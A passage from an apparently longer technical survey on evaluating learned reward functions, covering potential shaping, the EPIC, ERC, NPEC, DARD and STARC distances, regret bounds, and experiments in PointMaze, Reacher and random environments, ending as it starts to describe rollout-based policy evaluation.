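$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}\big(\gamma\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1})\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

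*PhysEDA* (2026), a paper on electronic design automation, uses this telescoping sum in a short proof that shaping preserves the best policy. The policy cannot affect the starting state s₀, and the final state's term shrinks to zero in a long discounted trajectory. For episodes of limited length, every terminal state must also have a potential of zero, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026).

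Ng, Harada and Russell proved the result in 1999. They also proved a converse, that any other term added to a reward completely changes the optimal policies for some choice of reward and environment. Gleave and colleagues therefore call two rewards equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus potential shaping. This covers adding a constant c to every reward, which for γ below 1 is the same as shaping with the constant potential c/(γ − 1). Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies whatever the starting states and the effects of the actions, so a useful distance between them should be zero.

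### Removing the shaping

EPIC first converts each reward into a *canonically shaped* version, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\bar{R}(s') - \bar{R}(s) - \gamma\,\bar{R}$$

Here R̄(x) is the average reward for a step from state x, with a random action, to a random next state. R̄ without a state is the average when the starting state is random as well. The random states come from one chosen distribution and the actions from another, and all the draws are independent. Each term cancels part of any shaping that the reward contains. If m is the average potential of a randomly drawn state, shaping contributes the following amounts:

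| Term | What it measures | Contribution of the shaping |
|---|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | the reward of the transition itself | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| + γR̄(s′) | the average reward for a step out of s′ | γ²m − γΦ(s′) |
| − R̄(s) | the average reward for a step out of s | −γm + Φ(s) |
| − γR̄ | the average reward overall | −γ²m + γm |

The second term removes the potential of the next state, and the third removes the potential of the current one. Each leaves a multiple of m, and the fourth term cancels both, so the column adds up to zero.

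The robot's step from hall to kitchen can serve as a check, with both rooms equally likely. Under candidate A, this step earns 10. A step that starts in the kitchen earns −10 or 0, on average −5, which contributes 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5. A step that starts in the hall earns 0 or 10, on average 5, which is subtracted. The overall average is 0. The canonical reward is 10 − 4.5 − 5 − 0 = 0.5. Under the true reward, the same sum is 1 + 0.45 − 0.5 − 0.45, which is also 0.5. For both rewards, every step that ends in the kitchen has a canonical reward of 0.5, and every step that ends in the hall has −0.5. Under candidate B, the signs are reversed.

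The cancellation is exact for any distribution of states and actions, but the choice of distribution still matters when the learned reward has isolated errors. An error on one transition changes the averages, and therefore the canonical rewards of other transitions. Gleave and colleagues derive the size of this effect. With 100 equally likely states, 4 equally likely actions and γ = 0.99, an error of 1 on a single transition changes the averaged terms by at most 0.0025. If the distribution were concentrated on a few states, an error there would have a larger effect, so they recommend a broad distribution.

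### From canonical rewards to a distance

The second stage computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards and converts it into the *Pearson distance*:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Perfectly correlated rewards have distance 0, uncorrelated ones about 0.71, and exactly opposite ones 1. In the robot example, candidate A is at distance 0 from the true reward and candidate B is at distance 1. Because correlation ignores scale, multiplying a reward by 100 does not change the distance. A distance of 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.98.

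The square root makes D equal to half the root-mean-square difference between the canonical rewards, once each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. EPIC therefore subtracts one reward from the other after removing the differences that do not affect behaviour. As a result, D satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that the distance from one reward to another is never more than the distance via a third. Because D can also be zero between distinct rewards, it is a pseudometric. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that this is ideal for recognizing equivalent rewards with different numerical values.

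Computing the correlation requires a coverage distribution over transitions, which researchers usually obtain by recording a random policy, an expert, or both. They take the separate state and action distributions for the first stage from the same recordings. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out that the correlation uses transitions as they occurred, but the canonical reward pairs states drawn independently. Some of these pairs are states that no action connects, such as a household robot being on one side of a room and then immediately on the other. The learned reward has no training data for such transitions, so its values there can be arbitrary.

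Gleave and colleagues deliberately include impossible steps, since a step that is impossible during training may become possible in another environment. For example, in a grid of nine squares, two of their hand-written rewards, Path and Cliff, have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under Cliff takes a detour to avoid a square with a penalty of 4, while the best policy under Path doesn't. Training a policy in the grid without slipping would make the rewards look equivalent, but their EPIC distance is 0.27.

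In such a small grid one can calculate the distance exactly, and for larger problems Gleave and colleagues estimate it from samples:

1. They draw a batch of transitions from the coverage distribution.
2. They draw a second batch of states and actions, independently of each other.
3. For every transition in the first batch, they estimate the second and third terms of the canonical reward by averaging over the second batch. They leave out the fourth term, which is the same for every transition and cannot affect a correlation.
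4. They compute the Pearson distance between the two sets of canonical rewards.

With 32,768 samples in each batch, computing the EPIC distance takes about a billion evaluations of each reward function. Each evaluation needs little compute, and none requires reinforcement learning.

### Two simpler distances, and how shaping defeats one of them

Gleave and colleagues defined two baselines. *Episode return correlation* (ERC) is the Pearson distance between the returns that the two rewards assign to a set of trajectories. ERC reduces the scatter plot of predicted against true returns to a number, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses as those plots, including a weakness that arises from shaping.

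Shaping changes a trajectory's return by γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If every trajectory starts and ends in the same state, this change is constant, so the correlation stays the same. If the starting state varies, the size of the change depends on where the trajectory starts. Suppose there are two starting states, X and Y, and each has two trajectories, with true returns of 1 and 2. In the table below, X has a nonzero potential and every other state has a potential of zero.

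| Predicted returns before shaping | Potential of X added to the true reward | Potential of X added to the learned reward | Correlation | ERC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the true returns | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Same as the true returns | 0 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.671 |
| Same as the true returns | −10 | 10 | −0.98 | 0.995 |
| 1 and 2 swapped | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | 1.000 |
| 1 and 2 swapped | 10 | 10 | 0.98 | 0.100 |

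In the first three rows the learned reward is perfect, and in the last two it gets every comparison between trajectories from the same starting state wrong. None of the shaping affects which policy is best, yet it moves ERC across almost its whole range. Larger potentials bring the distance as close to 0 or 1 as one likes, and intermediate potentials produce the values in between. (The published argument shapes both rewards with the same potential throughout, but this can only push the correlation towards 1. Pushing it towards −1 takes opposite potentials, as in the third row.)

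This problem affects T-REX less than the example suggests. Its network computes the reward from a single state, but a shaping term depends on two successive states, so the learned reward cannot include a shaping term unless the potential is constant. The true reward can still include one, and so can the rewards that many other methods learn for transitions.

The other baseline, *nearest point in equivalence class* (NPEC), also subtracts one reward from the other, but in place of the first reward it uses whichever equivalent reward has the smallest average difference from the second. It then divides that difference by the one found in the same way when the first reward is zero everywhere, which puts the distance between 0 and 1. The result can depend on which reward comes first. Suppose there are two states, the agent can never leave the one it is in, and there is no discounting. One reward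 gives 0 and 2 in these states, and the other gives 1 and 1. NPEC is then 0.5 from the first reward to the second and 1 from the second to the first.

Except in small problems, NPEC also requires training a neural network to find the best potential, and this search can fail. Gleave and colleagues tested all three distances on PointMass, in which an agent accelerates left or right along a line to try to reach the centre. They compared two equivalent rewards: one was 1 near the centre and 0 elsewhere, and the other was a shaped version of it. EPIC's estimate of the distance between them was below 0.001. NPEC's was 0.58 because of search error, and ERC's was 0.56 because the starting position varied. On simulated robots, NPEC's estimates often exceeded its theoretical maximum of 1.

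ERC did well on the robots, where all the rewards had similar shaping. For Hopper, it gave lower distances between rewards for running and for backflips when both rewarded movement in the same direction. EPIC missed this similarity and put them about 0.71 apart regardless of direction, as though they were unrelated.

### The regret bound

A small distance is useful only if it says something about the policy that training will produce. Gleave and colleagues prove such a result for environments with finitely many states and actions. Let R be the true reward, J the true return of a policy, π\* the best policy under the true reward, and π̂ the best policy under the learned one. The regret of following π̂ satisfies

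$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{16K\,\|R\|_2\,D}{1-\gamma}$$

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward over the coverage distribution. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is there because errors on single steps accumulate over a trajectory. The 16 is the product of three steps in the proof. A factor of 2 comes from converting D into an average difference between the standardized rewards, another 2 from the fact that the error can affect the returns of both policies, and a factor of 4 from returning to the original scale.

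K measures how well the coverage distribution represents what the two optimal policies do. K must be large enough that K times the coverage probability of any transition is at least the probability with which either policy makes that transition at any time step. If π̂ makes some transition with probability 0.2 at one time step and the coverage distribution gives it a probability of 0.001, K is at least 200. If the coverage distribution omits that transition, no K is large enough and there is no bound.

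D may have to be very small for the bound to be useful. Suppose the true reward is always +1 or −1, so that ‖R‖₂ = 1, and γ is 0.99. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, so regret cannot exceed 200. The bound is 1,600 × K × D, and K is at least 1, so the bound adds nothing unless D is below 0.125. If the environment is also deterministic and the best policy passes through 50 different successive transitions, the policy makes each transition with probability 1 at its time step. The coverage distribution must divide its probability among all 50, so K is at least 50, and the bound helps only if D is below 0.0025. For comparison, the smallest distance of any learned reward in the maze experiment below is 0.026.

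The bound is therefore more useful as a guarantee that regret goes to zero as the distance does. Gleave and colleagues extend this guarantee to continuous states and actions, provided the rewards change smoothly and the coverage distribution includes every possible transition. It also holds in environments with different dynamics, as long as the coverage distribution includes what the optimal policies do there.

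K also raises the same difficulty as the return comparisons, because one of the two policies that determine it is the policy optimized for the learned reward, and nobody knows what that policy does until someone trains it. A uniform distribution over all combinations of state, action and next state avoids this problem, because K is then at most the number of combinations. But that number is already 9 × 5 × 9 = 405 in the nine-square grid with five actions. Gleave and colleagues suggest covering all plausible transitions and leaving out unlikely or impossible ones, which requires some judgement about where the optimized policy might go.

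Skalse and colleagues point out that the proof treats EPIC as a difference between standardized rewards, which is valid only if the correlation uses the same distribution as the canonical rewards, with states drawn independently. Recorded behaviour doesn't meet this condition because each state follows from the one before, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the experiments. They also object that the bound concerns the wrong kind of regret.

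Finally, a small EPIC distance limits the regret under the right conditions, but a large distance is only a reason for suspicion, because it doesn't imply that a policy will do badly. For example, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies have the same return, and even the worst learned reward causes no regret. Gleave and colleagues conclude that no distance can guarantee a minimum regret for arbitrary environments.

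### Four learned rewards in a maze

To see whether the distance predicts the outcome of training in practice, Gleave and colleagues used PointMaze, in which a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned four rewards, all from synthetic data based on the true reward:

- *Regression* fitted a network directly to true rewards of single transitions.
- *Preferences* fitted a network to comparisons between trajectories of five steps.
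- Two versions of AIRL learned from 100,000 time steps of expert demonstrations. In one the reward depended only on the state, in the other on the state and the action.

They measured each reward's distance from the true one under three coverage distributions, which came from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture that switched between the two with probability 0.05 at each step. They then used PPO to train new policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved so that a policy from the original maze would run into it. Distances in the table are multiplied by 1,000. Returns are true returns averaged over nine training runs, and returns closer to zero are better.

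| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

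The two rewards with small distances produced policies about as good as those trained on the true reward, even in the changed maze. The two with large distances produced poor policies in both mazes, although the policies that AIRL had trained alongside its rewards did well in the original maze. With random coverage, the four distances correspond to correlations of 0.997, 0.991, 0.35 and −0.20 between the canonical rewards.

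The separation is clear, but it is between only two groups, and no learned reward has a distance between 0.1 and 0.4. Within the better group, the distance doesn't predict which reward leads to better policies. In the changed maze, the preference reward led to better policies than the regression reward, although it was further from the true reward. Its policies also had a higher true return than those trained on the true reward, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (−5.22 to −4.88 against −7.14 to −5.82). The optimal policy for the true reward cannot have a lower true return than any other policy, so the preference reward must have been easier for PPO to optimize. No measure computed only from the rewards can detect this effect.

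With random coverage, ERC would have led to the same conclusion, with distances of 0.010, 0.025, 0.549 and 0.803 for the four rewards. EPIC's advantage is that its results change less with the choice of coverage. Measured by EPIC, the state-only AIRL reward was 8 times as far from the true reward as the preference reward was under random coverage, and 5 times as far under expert coverage. These ratios were 22 and 1.5 for ERC, and 96 and 2 for NPEC.

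EPIC can also give misleading results when the coverage distribution is badly chosen. In one test, Gleave and colleagues confined a random policy to a tiny square that excluded the goal. The regression reward's distance from the true reward rose from 0.036 to 0.705, which was larger than the distance for one of the failed AIRL rewards. They report that EPIC's ranking changed under only one of four deliberately poor distributions, but their figures show a second change, in which the two AIRL rewards swapped places. They also built a fifth reward by hand to defeat the distance measures. It was nearly indistinguishable from the true reward under expert coverage, but it led to policies as bad as AIRL's.

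The experiment is also an easier test for the learned rewards than learning from ranked demonstrations would be. The regression and preference rewards were trained on transitions sampled from the coverage distributions, so their small distances mainly show agreement where they had training data. For T-REX, a coverage distribution consisting of the demonstrations would give a similarly small distance without testing extrapolation. To test extrapolation, the coverage has to include behaviour better than the demonstrations, as well as bad behaviour that the learned reward might overvalue.

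### Distance and regret during training

Gleave and colleagues also saved copies of each reward during training, measured their distances with the mixture coverage, and trained a policy on each copy to determine its regret. In their plots, distance and regret follow each other closely for all four methods. Both fall quickly for regression and preferences, and more slowly and erratically for AIRL. The paper gives no correlation coefficient. Almost any measure of error would show some of this agreement, since a reward tends to improve in every respect during training, but AIRL's erratic course makes this less likely to be the full explanation.

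Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, compared 49,152 pairs of random reward functions, and found a correlation of 0.778 between EPIC distance and regret. A linear fit would account for about 60% of the variation in regret. Because the rewards were random, the correlation may not carry over to rewards fitted to rankings. Still, it suggests that EPIC distance is informative about regret on average but unreliable for a single reward.

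### What it costs, and what it needs

Gleave and colleagues timed 25 comparisons among five PointMass rewards on one workstation. The confidence interval in the table is the widest of the 25, and the PPO estimate covers three training runs per reward.

| Method | Time | Widest 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, 4,096 samples per batch | 17 seconds | 0.023 |
| EPIC, 32,768 samples per batch | 1 hour 52 minutes | 0.006 |
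| ERC | 23 minutes | 0.016 |
| NPEC | 8 hours 16 minutes | 0.316 |
| Training policies with PPO | 4 hours 6 minutes | – |

(The paper's main text gives 31 hours for the NPEC comparisons.) The quick version of EPIC is accurate enough to tell good rewards from bad ones in an experiment like PointMaze. It is also several hundred times faster than training policies, so it is practical to check a reward repeatedly while it is still being learned.

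EPIC's need for the true reward is usually a bigger obstacle than computing time. Because EPIC distance satisfies the triangle inequality, a stand-in reward can partly substitute for the true one. Suppose a benchmark's designers fit a stand-in to a large amount of human data and establish that its distance from the true reward is at most 0.1. If a new learned reward is 0.05 from the stand-in, it is at most 0.15 from the true reward, which means a correlation of at least 0.955. Others can then test their rewards against the stand-in without consulting the true reward again. But the designers must first query the true reward on enough transitions to establish the 0.1 bound, and the result holds only for the coverage distribution used.

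When no trusted reference reward is available, Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances among several learned rewards and looking for clusters. They argue that a large cluster is more likely to be correct because several methods have arrived at a similar result, and that inspecting one member closely would then provide some assurance about the others. The argument is strongest when the methods use different data. Rewards fitted to the same ranked demonstrations all lack information about behaviour better than the demonstrations, so if their networks generalize in similar ways, they can agree closely and all be wrong.

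## Distances that use the environment's dynamics: DARD and STARC

EPIC ignores the environment's *dynamics*, the rules that determine which state follows each action. It may therefore average over many impossible steps when it removes shaping, and a learned reward's values for those steps are arbitrary. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* gives the example of a ten-by-ten grid. If every square could lead to every other, there would be at least 10,000 steps, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400. At least 96% of the steps in EPIC's averages would then be impossible. Two later distances use the dynamics to reduce this problem.

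### DARD replaces random states with reachable ones

Wulfe and colleagues proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) in 2022. It keeps EPIC's two stages but draws next states from a model of the environment, which can be the simulator itself or a network trained to predict what happens next. The canonical reward becomes

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

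where A is a random action, S′ is a state that a random action leads to from s, and S″ is a state that one leads to from s′. DARD is the Pearson distance between two rewards transformed in this way.

If an agent in a corridor of numbered squares can always step left or right, and it steps from 5 to 6, then S′ is 4 or 6 and S″ is 5 or 7. The first two terms inside the brackets use steps from 6 to its neighbours and from 5 to its neighbours, all of which are possible. The last term uses steps from 4 or 6 to 5 or 7, and the one from 4 to 7 is impossible. This term has to pair S′ with S″ so that their potentials cancel those in the other terms. DARD therefore still evaluates some impossible steps, but they are short jumps close to the possible ones.

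Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent steers towards a series of goals while avoiding moving balls. In Reacher, a robot arm with two joints reaches for a target. They compared five rewards with the true one:

- *Shaped* is the true reward plus potential shaping.
- *Noisy* equals the shaped reward on possible steps and is random on impossible ones.
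- *Regression* is a network fitted to the shaped reward on recorded steps.
- *Shuffled regression* is the same kind of network trained on randomly paired states, like the ones EPIC uses.
- *Preferences* is a network fitted to comparisons between short trajectories.

The distances below are multiplied by 1,000 and use coverage from a random policy. The returns are true returns of policies trained on each reward, averaged over five runs.

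| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.61 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Noisy | 0 | 642 | 12.2 | 0 | 529 | 83.4 |
| Shuffled regression | 12.3 | 14.4 | 11.9 | 30.9 | 27.3 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 28.4 | 690 | 12.0 | 49.7 | 182 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 110 | 697 | 10.8 | 63.5 | 165 | 32.8 |

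In Bouncing Balls, the EPIC distance between the regression reward and the true reward was 0.69, about the same as for an unrelated reward, even though the regression reward produced good policies. Training the regression reward on shuffled steps reduced the distance to 0.014, so impossible steps account for nearly all of the original distance.

The preference reward in Reacher is the only one in the table that led to clearly bad policies. EPIC gave it a slightly smaller distance from the true reward than it gave the regression reward, but the difference is within the margin of error. DARD correctly placed the preference reward farther away, at 0.064 versus 0.050 with random coverage and 0.251 versus 0.184 with expert coverage.

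DARD would still have been a poor warning on its own, because someone who saw only the figure of 0.064 would have had little reason to worry. A difference of 0.014 in distance went with a 60% drop in return. In Bouncing Balls, a reward at a distance of 0.110 produced better policies than the true reward, which came last, probably because shaping makes training easier.

Both environments also suited DARD. Wulfe and colleagues chose inputs for the Bouncing Balls network that made it unreliable on impossible steps, and they altered Reacher so that neighbouring steps had clearly different rewards. DARD subtracts the rewards of nearby steps from one another, so if these are almost equal, the difference is mostly noise from the network. In PointMaze, where Gleave and colleagues had tested EPIC, the regression reward's DARD distance was 0.195 with random coverage and 0.480 with expert coverage,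 compared with 0.015 and 0.034 for EPIC. Making each time step five times longer reduced the DARD distances to 0.016 and 0.048.

An inaccurate model can also make DARD too small. In Reacher with expert coverage, a learned model predicted movements that were too large near the target, which lowered the preference reward's distance from 0.251 to 0.210. Wulfe and colleagues also discuss a model of road traffic that never predicts a collision because collisions are rare. If the recorded data contain no collisions either, as would happen with demonstrations by careful drivers, DARD may treat two rewards as equivalent when they differ only in how they score a collision.

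### The STARC recipe

Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), by Skalse and colleagues, is a recipe for a whole family of distances:

1. Canonicalize both rewards, which removes differences that cannot affect how the rewards order policies in the given environment.
2. Normalize each result by dividing it by its size, for example the square root of its sum of squares. This removes differences of scale.
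3. Take a distance between the two normalized rewards.

The first step removes *S′-redistribution* as well as shaping. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average, so it leaves every policy's return unchanged. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 10 for one and 0 for the other is worth the same on average as 5 for both. Rewards for impossible outcomes drop out because those outcomes have probability zero. Skalse and Abate had already proved that two rewards order all policies identically in an environment only if they differ by some combination of shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling.

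The most practical way to canonicalize is *value-adjusted levelling* (VAL):

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'\sim\tau(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

Here τ(s, a) is the distribution of next states, π is any fixed policy, and V^π(s) is the average return of π from state s under the reward R. The result is the average return from taking action a once in state s and then following π, minus V^π(s).

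For the robot that earns 1 for every step ending in the kitchen, let π stay or move at random, with γ = 0.9. V^π is then 5 in both rooms, so a step into the kitchen has a canonical reward of 1 − 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 0.5. Shaping with a potential of 10 for the kitchen raises the reward for moving there from the hall to 10, but lowers V^π in the kitchen to −5. The canonical reward for this step is still 10 − 5 + 0.9 × (−5) = 0.5.

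VAL can be estimated by trying actions and seeing what follows, without a formula for the dynamics. But it also requires V^π, which in a large environment means training another neural network. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* objects that this can take about as much computation as learning a policy, which these distances are supposed to avoid. It proposes SRRD, a distance that takes less computation and adds further averages to EPIC's canonical reward to handle datasets that contain only a small share of all transitions.

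### Soundness and completeness

Suppose the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as policy π₁. Replacing π₁ with π₂ then seems harmless, but it may reduce the true return. Skalse and colleagues measure the reduction as a fraction of the range of true returns, from the worst possible policy to the best. The *worst-case regret* W is the largest such fraction over all pairs of policies:

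$$W = \max_{\pi_1,\pi_2:\;\hat J(\pi_2)\ge \hat J(\pi_1)} \frac{J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)}{\max_\pi J(\pi)-\min_\pi J(\pi)}$$

where J is the true return and Ĵ the predicted one. A distance d is *sound* if there is a constant U such that W ≤ U·d for all pairs of rewards, and *complete* if there is a positive constant L such that W ≥ L·d (apart from a technical condition for rewards that rate all policies equally). With a sound distance, a small value guarantees low worst-case regret. With a complete one, low worst-case regret is possible only if the distance is small, so a large value is a genuine warning.

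Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete when there are finitely many states and actions. They also prove that any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors, and conclude that no other distance can substantially improve on STARC. But the constants depend on the environment, and they prove only that such constants exist, so a reader cannot tell from a STARC distance of 0.1 alone how much regret to expect.

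EPIC has neither property. The following example shows why it is not sound. An agent presses one of two buttons at each step, after which a fair coin decides whether the next state is Heads or Tails. The true reward is 1,000 for Heads and −1,000 for Tails, plus 1 if the agent pressed the left button. The learned reward is the same except that the extra 1 is for the right button. The agent cannot affect the coin, so the large amounts average to zero whatever it does, and only the buttons matter. A policy trained on the learned reward always presses the right button, which is the worst policy under the true reward, so W is 1, its highest possible value. But the two rewards share the large amounts, so their EPIC distance with uniform coverage is 0.0005. VAL averages over the coin flip, which cancels the large amounts and makes the distance between the rewards as large as possible.

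EPIC's regret bound still holds in this example because it is proportional to the size of the true reward, which is about 1,000. With γ = 0.9, the regret is 10, and the bound is at least 80. Skalse and colleagues argue that this bound is inadequate, since 10 is the whole difference between the best policy and the worst. They prove that such pairs of rewards exist in every environment. To construct a pair, they take a reward and its negative, shrink both, and add the same large component to each, chosen so that the dynamics make it irrelevant. In a deterministic environment, that component consists of rewards for impossible steps.

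EPIC is also not complete. Skalse and colleagues use examples like the following to show that the EPIC distance can be positive even when two rewards order all policies identically under all possible dynamics. Suppose a robot can earn a reward only by pressing a button in the hall. The true reward for a press is 1 if the robot is in the hall afterwards and 0.1 if it is in the kitchen, and the learned reward swaps these two numbers. Whatever the chances of ending up in each room, both rewards favour pressing the button in the hall as much and as early as possible, so they order all policies identically. With two rooms, two actions, uniform distributions and γ = 0.9, the EPIC distance is still 0.70, about the same as for unrelated rewards.

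DARD does not fix these faults. Wulfe and colleagues prove no regret bound for it, and Skalse and colleagues show that impossible transitions can still make the distance between two rewards positive even when both rank all policies the same way.

### The case for EPIC

Suppose the dynamics in the coin example change so that each button decides how the coin lands. The 1,000 for Heads now matters far more than the 1 for a button, and the two rewards agree about almost everything, as the small EPIC distance suggests. EPIC's regret bound still holds in the new environment, whereas a STARC distance applies to only one environment. Skalse and colleagues also extend EPIC's bound from optimal policies to any pair of policies.

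Skalse and colleagues do not consider this a serious limitation, because one can calculate the distance using the dynamics of the environment where the policy will run. That works if the environment is available for testing. It is harder for a household robot maker who wants one reward to work in thousands of homes, and EPIC's independence from the dynamics is an advantage there.

### Which distance tracks regret best in random environments

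Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures in the experiment where EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778. The measures combined different ways of canonicalizing, normalizing and taking a distance. Random rewards are almost always unrelated, so they blended one reward of each pair into the other in 16 steps to get some pairs that were close together.

The table shows each measure's correlation with regret. L₂ is the square root of the sum of squares, as in EPIC, and L₁ is the sum of absolute values. Some measures in the last column use norms that weight each transition by its probability.

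| Canonicalization | L₂ for both steps | L₁ for both steps | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.861 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 |
| VAL without removing S′-redistribution | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.876 |

With L₂ throughout, replacing EPIC with VAL increases the share of the variation in regret that a linear fit explains from about 61% to 73%. Changing the norm can matter just as much. DARD with its best norms did slightly better than VAL with L₂, and the measure with the highest correlation is not a STARC distance, because it doesn't remove S′-redistribution. That measure uses a weighted norm, which ignores impossible transitions, so perhaps much of VAL's advantage also comes from ignoring them. VAL is more robust, though. With a normalization step, its correlation was never below 0.70, while EPIC's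 fell as low as 0.05 with badly chosen norms.

The theorems concern worst-case regret, but in this experiment Skalse and colleagues considered only optimal policies and averaged the loss from using each reward's policy under the other reward. The correlations are therefore evidence about the outcome of perfect training, which is closer to practical use, but they don't test the guarantee for all pairs of policies. The researchers also computed the rewards and dynamics exactly, which is impossible in most applications.

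### Estimating STARC in Reacher

In Reacher, which has continuous states and actions, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples. They used VAL with L₂ and trained a network to predict V^π for a random policy. On this scale, equivalent rewards are 0 apart, unrelated ones about 1.41 and opposite ones 2.

| Reward compared with the true one | Exact distance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
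| True reward plus random shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a less important second target | not given | 1.26 |
| Random reward | about 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 2 | 1.71 |

The estimated distances are in the expected order, but two equivalent rewards came out 0.90 apart. Independent errors in two canonical rewards make them look less related than they are, which pulls every distance towards 1.41. The estimate of 0.90 corresponds to a correlation of 0.60 when the real one is 1, and the estimate of 1.71 for the negative reward corresponds to −0.46 when the real one is −1. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimates are too large because the calculation adds up absolute values, so errors cannot cancel. This cannot fully explain the results, since the estimate for the negative reward is too small.

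Such estimates can rank rewards, as Skalse and colleagues say, but they cannot serve as absolute distances. A learned reward with an estimated distance of 0.90 from the true one could be perfect or seriously flawed. Even the ranking may be fragile, because the reward with a second target was estimated to be only 0.12 closer to the true reward than a random reward was. The appendix also describes a reward that matches the true one on possible transitions and is random elsewhere. It would have tested STARC's main advantage directly, but the results don't include it.

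### Recent use on learned neural rewards

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends reward distances for offline evaluation when a dataset contains true rewards. Recent studies of this kind mostly use EPIC, and their results conflict. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) evaluates rewards computed by vision-language models, which process both images and text. Fine-tuning lowered the EPIC distance to the true reward in every environment, and policies also learned faster from the fine-tuned rewards. This agrees with EPIC's results in PointMaze, but the study compares each model only with its fine-tuned version, which is an easy test.

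*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports less encouraging results. It examines four methods that revise a reward repeatedly, on a set of robot-arm tasks called MT10 and on simulated tasks in MuJoCo. The EPIC distance to the benchmark's own reward was almost uncorrelated with the trained policy's score. The Spearman correlation, which is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks, was −0.08 on MT10 and +0.08 on MuJoCo, whereas a useful distance would have a clearly negative correlation. On individual tasks, it ranged from −0.4 to +0.4.

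This result doesn't rule out reward distances in general. The comparison used only 1,024 transitions, all from a competent policy, so it could not detect reward errors on behaviour that such a policy avoids. A reward can also differ greatly from the benchmark's and still lead to a good policy, which is a false alarm that an incomplete distance allows. Even so, choosing among these rewards with EPIC would have worked little better than chance.

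*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) learns a reward for robot tasks by minimizing EPIC distance, instead of using the distance for evaluation. A small distance on the training data is therefore no evidence that the learned reward extrapolates.

### Why samples near the demonstrations cannot confirm the guarantee

Extrapolation appears to need a worst-case guarantee, because such a guarantee covers every policy, including the one that training will find. The random environments have 32 states and 4 actions, so the guarantee covers 4³² deterministic policies, about 18 billion billion. Calculating the distance takes only the dynamics and the average values of both rewards for all 128 combinations of state and action. Covering every combination is much harder in Reacher, where a state consists of 11 numbers and an action of 2, so just ten values for each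 number would give 10¹³ combinations. Skalse and colleagues drew states and actions uniformly, which is possible in a simulator, but recorded demonstrations provide samples only from the places where the demonstrators went.

Suppose the true reward lies between 0 and 1, and the learned reward matches it everywhere except in one state that no demonstrator reached. Staying in that state earns a learned reward of 2 per step but a true reward of 0. If the coverage distribution gives staying there a probability of one in a million, a sample of 10,000 transitions has a 1% chance of including it. Even with infinitely many samples, the root-mean-square difference between the two rewards would be 0.002. Yet a policy trained on the learned reward will stay in that state if it finds it, and can lose nearly all the available true return. Soundness still holds, but only because U grows as the probability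 shrinks.

Canonicalizing with VAL could make the error visible in other states, since V^π would be too high in states from which π tends to reach the spot. But a random policy will seldom get there from the demonstrated states, so the effect on the samples is likely to be tiny. Giving the spot more weight would solve the problem, but choosing the weights would require knowing that the spot exists and what the true reward is there.

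## Training a policy on the learned reward and scoring it with the true one

Policy-based evaluation may reveal errors that a reward distance misses, and evaluators don't have to guess where those errors are. Gleave and colleagues call it the rollout method and note that researchers have used it since the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning.

### The procedure

1. Fix the learned reward, so that nothing the new policy does can change it.
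2. Train new policies on it from random starting weights, using several random seeds.
3. Record the predicted and the true return at regular intervals, without letting the true return influence training.
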